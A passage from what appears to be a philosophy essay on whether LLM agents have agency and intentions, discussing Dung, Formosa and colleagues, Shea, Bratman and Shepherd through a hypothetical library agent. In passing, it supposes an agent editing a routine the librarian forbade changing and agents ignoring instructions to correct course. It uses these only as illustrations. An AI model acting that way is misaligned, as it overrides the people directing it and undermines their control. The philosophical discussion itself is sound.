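The loop makes the most difference to efficacy, because the same network that could only advise the librarian can now make the repair. It makes the least difference to intentionality. Dung counts a system as acting for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. The library agent might write that it should leave the old test in place because the librarian relies on it. This would be something like reflection if the agent had been about to delete the test and writing the sentence stopped it, but it may be only commentary if the agent would have left the test alone anyway.

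Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, are more sceptical and deny that present AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that people fix the systems' objectives in advance and that the systems can't adapt as a bacterium does. They accept that basic agency may not require experience, so their argument doesn't depend on AI systems lacking it.

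The objection about adaptation applies more to a single reply than to the loop. The library agent changed its approach when it learned about the postal returns, even though its weights stayed the same. A system can also act on objectives it didn't choose. A bacterium doesn't choose to value survival, and a plumber fixes a tap intentionally although the customer chose the job. Formosa and colleagues argue much more convincingly that these systems lack full autonomy. On their view, full autonomy requires an agent to examine and revise its own values, which most intentional actions don't involve.

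### Coherence and intention

Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness, a pattern in a system's behaviour, from goal-directedness, which depends on real internal representations. A theory based on patterns of behaviour implies coherence, because behaviour that constantly undermined itself wouldn't show a goal. On a theory based on internal representations, however, a system might represent two goals but achieve neither, because it served one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Shea's human example is someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends, and who has to weigh these in a fairly stable way. Shea adds that the more ways a system has of pursuing goals, the more it needs mechanisms to keep them consistent.

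When such mechanisms are weak, an agent can act against its own goal, as in the investment experiments. An agent that buys stocks for profit while holding on to others for their low emissions has the right goal represented somewhere, but part of its behaviour works against it. The useless key is a smaller example. These agents are better integrated than the anarchic hand, because telling them something usually changes what they do. But an agent that ignores instructions to correct its course is not integrated by the standard applied to the hand, at least for that part of the run.

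Whether the library agent intends to fix the fee depends mainly on how coherent its plan remains as it works. If the agent is the running instance, its working plan seems to be a plan-state in Shepherd's sense. Bratman also expects an intention to last and to settle conflicts with other projects. Suppose the librarian writes halfway through the task that nobody may change the postal routine until Friday. The agent treats its plan much as a person treats an intention if it finishes the rest, leaves the routine alone and records what remains to be done, but not if it edits the routine anyway or forgets the postal returns.

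The better agents can do this sort of thing over tasks that would take a person hours, so it is reasonable to say they intend some of what they do, in Shepherd's sense and to a fair extent in Bratman's. But the intention lasts only as long as its record. If the scaffold discards the text on Thursday night and keeps no notes, nothing on Friday will intend to fix the postal returns, even if the same network is still handling other people's requests.
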